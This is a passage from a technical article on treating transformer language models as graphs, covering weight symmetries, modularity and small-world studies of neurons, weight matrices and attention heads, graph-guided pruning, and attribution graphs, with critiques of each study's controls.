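where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are trained matrices and the shares $\alpha_{ts}$ add up to 1. The model computes these shares anew for every text. If two earlier tokens receive scores of 2 and 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. In another sentence the scores might be 0 and 2, and the shares would be reversed although no weight has changed. The strength of the connection between two positions is therefore not a property of the trained weights.

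Residual connections remove the layered structure, because whatever one component adds to the residual stream is available to all later components. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks with two components each, so 2,016 pairs of components are linked, compared with 63 in a simple chain.

Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, then multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain. A gain of 5 followed by a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a gain of 1 followed by a weight of 1, so strengths are comparable only after the gains have been multiplied into the weights. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models, normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the coordinates add up to zero before the gains apply. Adding 0.01 to each of a neuron's 4,096 incoming weights, after the gains are multiplied in, therefore raises its in-strength by about 41 but doesn't change its response. The same argument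 applies to outgoing weights, because every later component subtracts the mean again, so neither the in-strength nor the out-strength of a feedforward neuron affects the output in these models.

Newer models such as Llama and Qwen do not subtract the mean, but their feedforward neurons are gated, which means each has two sets of incoming weights. The Llama model that Martra pruned has neurons of this kind. One of the two sets bypasses the activation function. If we multiply that set by any nonzero number and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number, the model's output does not change. Unlike the factor for a ReLU neuron, this number can be negative, so even the sign of a neuron's strength is arbitrary.

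The most serious problem is that the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. If the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match, the weights change but the model still computes the same function. A neuron with incoming weights 1 and −1 has an in-strength of 0, but after a rotation by 45 degrees the weights can become 1.41 and 0, which gives an in-strength of 1.41. Rotation preserves only the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, so with 4,096 coordinates and a length of 1, the in-strength can be anywhere between −64 and 64.

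Training depends on the choice of rotation. The Adam optimiser scales each weight's update separately, and trained language models often have a few coordinates with unusually large values. A pattern of strengths across coordinates may therefore reflect the optimiser, but one would need to show that it matters for the computation.

### The parts that still form a bipartite graph

The description from the first section still applies inside a feedforward block. One matrix (two if there is a gate) connects the coordinates of the stream to the neurons, and another connects the neurons back to the coordinates. Each matrix is an ordinary bipartite graph, which is why Jankowski and colleagues could apply their probes to DistilBERT one matrix at a time.

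The neurons in such a graph are more meaningful than the stream's coordinates, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes what the model computes. A measure can avoid depending on the stream's coordinates by using the lengths of a neuron's weight vectors, or a product of matrices in which the coordinates cancel. If $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ holds the outgoing weights of one block and $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ the incoming weights of a later one, the product $W_{\mathrm{out}}W_{\mathrm{in}}$ links neurons directly to neurons and is the same for every rotation of the stream's coordinates.

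Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the output matrix gives its direct effect on the score of each word in the vocabulary. Each coordinate of the result has a fixed meaning because it corresponds to a known word. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) used statistics of these effects to identify types of neuron. Neurons that promote a particular group of words have a lopsided distribution with a heavy positive tail. Another type has large outgoing weights but hardly affects the differences between word scores. These neurons change the size of the residual stream, which makes the model more or less confident through the final normalisation. The size of their weights alone would wrongly suggest that they strongly promote words. The statistics worked because they described the shape of the distribution over known words, which a sum would have erased.

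### A language model built as a graph of neurons

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by changing the architecture. Its model, from the company Pathway, performs about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. All its layers share weights. Its neurons' activations are never negative, and typically only about 5% of the neurons are active for a given token.

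To pass signals between neurons, an encoder matrix $E$ compresses the activity of all neurons into a bottleneck of a few hundred numbers, and a decoder matrix $D$ expands these again, followed by a ReLU. The product $G = DE$ therefore gives a weight for every pair of neurons, and it does not depend on the choice of coordinates inside the bottleneck.

The team examined this graph in models with 24 million parameters, 32,768 neurons and a bottleneck of 256. They divided the neurons into four groups of 8,192, which gave 16 matrices of about 67 million weights each. In each of five training runs, 12 of the 16 matrices had the expected distribution, a bell curve of noise with a heavy tail of large positive weights. The detailed results come from one matrix that the team chose as representative.

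Keeping only weights of at least 1.2 left 46,820 edges, or 0.07% of the total. Most neurons had few edges and some had very many, a heavy-tailed distribution that resembled a power law. Outgoing edges were more evenly spread than incoming ones. In a drawing, the graph appeared to have a dense core and a sparse periphery.

Even a random graph this sparse, with the same number of vertices and edges, can be divided with a modularity of roughly 0.3, so positive modularity alone would not be surprising. Kosowski and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff and compared the trained graph with random graphs and with products of random low-rank matrices. The trained graph's modularity peaked at a cutoff of about 1.0 and stayed nearly constant beyond a million edges, while that of both baselines quickly fell to zero. This is good evidence that the communities come from training and not from the bottleneck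 or the choice of cutoff. A further baseline with the same degrees as the trained graph would show whether a few well-connected neurons account for part of the effect.

The link between these communities and the model's computation is theoretical. Suppose that a signal is spread evenly over a set $A$ of hidden units and that a neuron receives connections from a set $B$. Passing the signal through a random bottleneck of size $d$ gives the neuron an input close to

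$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}},$$

with an error of order $\sqrt{\log n / d}$ for $n$ neurons. If 100 units are active and 20 of the neuron's 25 connections lead to them, the input is 0.4. A neuron with only 5 connections to active units receives 0.1. With the sizes used here, the error term is about 0.2, so a suitable threshold could let the first neuron respond and keep the second silent in most cases. The low-rank design can thus pass signals within a community and suppress them elsewhere. That the trained model works this way is a plausible reading of its modular graph, but removing or silencing whole communities would be a more direct test.

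### Communities of weight matrices

A language model has too many weights for most graph algorithms, so some researchers use larger units as vertices. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used whole weight matrices as vertices in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the feedforward block.

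The edges connect matrices that serve similar skills, and the team built them in three steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require, from a list of 53 that included planning, working memory and empathy.
2. A pruning program removed the weights that mattered least for each dataset. The share of a matrix that survived, reduced if accuracy had changed much, became its link to the dataset.
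3. Combining the two sets of links gave every matrix a skill profile, and two matrices got a strong edge if their profiles had a large product.

The team then grouped the skills by the matrices they shared. These groups did not match the categories of textbook psychology, such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 in all three models, however much the team pruned.

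The communities of matrices did differ significantly in their skills. This result is weaker than it sounds, because shared skills defined the edges. Grouping matrices by skill profile tends to produce groups with different skill profiles, whatever the model does internally.

Bhandari and colleagues used fine-tuning as an independent test. For datasets that matched the skills of a community, they trained the matrices in that community, a random set of the same size, or all matrices. Training all matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the community changed the weights most but was no more accurate than training the random set. The team concluded that knowledge in these models is distributed rather than confined to modules.

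The control doesn't rule out that a skill is concentrated in one region of the model. To form the random sets, the team replaced each matrix with one of the same type from one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers have similar functions, the two sets would perform equally well even if the skill were concentrated in that region. Drawing the random sets from distant layers would test this.

### Attention heads as vertices

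Attention heads are between single neurons and whole matrices in size, and a model has only hundreds or a few thousand of them. Since the connections between heads depend on the input text, researchers usually use functional graphs, whose edges are based on activity.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, mainly studied Qwen3-8B while it solved ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. They recorded the size of each attention head's output at each generated token. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much information about the pair's next state was redundant (available from either head alone) and how much was synergistic (available only from both together). For example, knowing whether two digits have an even sum requires both digits.

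Heads with more synergy were concentrated in the middle layers, and heads with more redundancy in the early and late ones. Zhang and colleagues built a graph for each kind of interaction and reported that the synergy graph had high global efficiency (short paths between heads) and the redundancy graph had high modularity. They compared this with the organisation of the human brain, although they state in a revised version of the paper that their claims are purely computational.

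Modularity in the redundancy graph may follow from how redundancy works. If head A duplicates head B, and B duplicates C, then A and C will tend to duplicate each other, so groups form easily. To show something specific to language models, the graph would have to be more modular than one built from artificial signals with the same overall level of similarity. The method also reduces each head to a single number, so two heads that write different content look alike if their outputs grow and shrink together.

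The researchers' removal experiment is more informative about computation. They switched off heads in Gemma3-12B, another language model. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell most when they switched off the synergistic heads first, less when the order was random, and least when they started with the redundant heads. The experiment supports the ranking of the heads but does not test efficiency or modularity, because the ranking uses only each head's average synergy and redundancy.

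### Small-world graphs and reasoning

In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) claim that a graph measure of language models is connected to reasoning ability. In a small-world graph, the neighbours of a vertex are often neighbours of each other, yet any two vertices are only a few steps apart. Some brain studies have linked this pattern to higher intelligence.

The team gave each model 400 abstract puzzles and recorded the queries of every head, the vectors that a head uses to decide where to attend. Two heads were similar if their queries varied together across the puzzles. The most similar quarter of all pairs became edges. The small-world index is

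$$\mathrm{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{rand}}},$$

where $C$ is the average clustering (how often two neighbours of a head are linked) and $E$ is the global efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs. The values in the denominators come from random graphs with the same degrees. The table gives the results for the easier puzzles. Loss is the average penalty per token of the correct answer, so lower is better.

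| Model | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.92 |

The two columns rank the models identically, and the same is true for the harder puzzles. But ranking the models by parameter count (given in billions at the end of each name) produces the same order, except that the two 8B models tie. Larger models usually have more heads and do better on most tests, so six models are too few to separate the index's link to performance from the effect of size.

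Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training, which keeps size constant.

| Training step | Loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.509 | 0.68 |
| 11,000 | 0.468 | 0.80 |
| 30,000 | 0.434 | 0.80 |
| 65,000 | 0.225 | 0.81 |
| 71,000 | 0.172 | 0.83 |
| 113,000 | 0.162 | 0.98 |
| 143,000 | 0.137 | 1.01 |

The index and the loss again put the checkpoints in the same order, as any two quantities that change steadily during training would, but the sizes of their changes don't match. Between steps 30,000 and 71,000, the loss fell by 60% while the index barely moved. Over the next 42,000 steps, the index rose sharply while the loss hardly changed. The index was also below 1 for most of training, so the graph was less small-world than a random graph with the same degrees.

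At this density, the index mostly measures clustering. Linked heads are at distance 1 and all others at distance 2 or more, so efficiency cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. In a random graph of several hundred heads, almost any two heads share a neighbour, so efficiency comes very close to this limit unless the degrees are very uneven. An index well above 1 must therefore come from clustering, which similarity graphs tend to have anyway. If two signals each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, their correlation with each other is at least 0.28, a constraint that doesn't apply to random graphs with the same degrees.

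The similarity measure is also biased, because it can find agreement by chance when there are many coordinates and few puzzles. It uses canonical correlation, which finds the combinations of each head's query coordinates that agree best, and so sensibly avoids comparing arbitrary coordinates one by one. But if each head kept 100 dimensions, the highest correlation between two unrelated heads would still be about 0.87 over 400 puzzles. Shuffling the order of the puzzles separately for each head and rebuilding the graph would show how much of the clustering is due to chance. The tables also list standard deviations as large as 0.85 for an index of 0.68. Unless these are in different units, many of the differences between checkpoints are within the noise.

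### The pruning test

To go beyond correlation, Huang and colleagues looked at where important heads are in the graph. They divided the heads into communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's edge weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares going to each community. This sum is the disparity calculated over communities instead of single edges. A head with 80% of its weight in its own community and 10% in each of two others has a core score of 0.8 and a bridge score of 0.34.

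In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. Core scores were above the median for 49% of the most important quarter and 24% of the rest. The core-score figures are puzzling because they imply that only about 30% of all heads scored above the median, rather than the expected half.

The team then pruned six models and spared the heads and layers with high core and low bridge scores. Sparing them gave the lowest perplexity in all 24 combinations of model, pruning method and amount of pruning. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning 70% of the weights with Wanda, the method that multiplies each weight by the size of its input. The middle column shows ATP, a simple schedule that prunes later layers more than earlier ones and uses no graph.

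| Model | Same pruning everywhere | Later layers pruned more | Guided by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 415.6 | 264.1 | 256.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101.8 | 64.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 57.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.0 | 34.3 | 33.7 |

In these four models, the schedule without a graph achieved 74% to 95% of the improvement. The graph helped more with SparseGPT, a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 30.1 with uniform pruning, 28.9 with the schedule alone and 20.1 with the graph.

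The hypothesis about heads is harder to reconcile with an experiment that tested head scores and layer scores separately. Pruning Qwen3-8B with head scores alone gave a perplexity of about 97.6 with Wanda and 40.1 with SparseGPT, both worse than uniform pruning. Layer scores alone gave 58.3 and 30.3. The scores therefore seem useful mainly for deciding how much to prune each layer. Heads in the same layer may have similar scores because of their depth, so a fair control would shuffle the scores among layers, or among heads of the same layer, and prune again.

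### Attribution graphs

Research on how language models work now commonly uses graphs in a different way. Jankowski and colleagues say that such work, unlike their own, follows local circuits and leaves out the overall pattern of connections. An attribution graph describes what a model did with one prompt. Its vertices are the input tokens, the possible outputs, and the features or neurons that were active in between. An edge shows how much one vertex directly contributed to another.

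The five-neuron network from the first section shows the difference. Each hidden neuron contributes its activation times its outgoing weight to the output. For the input (1, 1), $h_1$ contributes 2.5 and $h_2$ contributes −4. For the input (1, 0), they contribute 2 and 0, so the attribution graph loses the edge from $h_2$ to the output, while the weight graph stays the same.

This approach deals with most of the obstacles in transformers by giving up generality. Researchers fix the attention shares and the normalisation at their values for a given prompt, so the remaining connections through the residual stream involve only multiplication and addition. The coordinates of the stream are not vertices in the graph.

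Anthropic researchers used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This confirmed a step in the computation, which none of the studies of communities or small worlds has done. However, the researchers found the method's results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through ordinary neurons and found small groups that handle the step from city to state.

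In the attribution graph of a feedforward network, a neuron's in-strength is exactly its pre-activation minus its bias. In the five-neuron network, for example, the in-strength of the output for the input (1, 1) is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which is the output itself. Averaging in-strength over a dataset gives $\sum_i \mu_i w_{ik}$, the weighted sum from the second section, with each weight multiplied by the mean activation of the sending neuron. A researcher could build a global graph of a language model by averaging attributions over many prompts in the same way, but large contributions with opposite signs on different prompts would cancel, just as positive and negative weights do.
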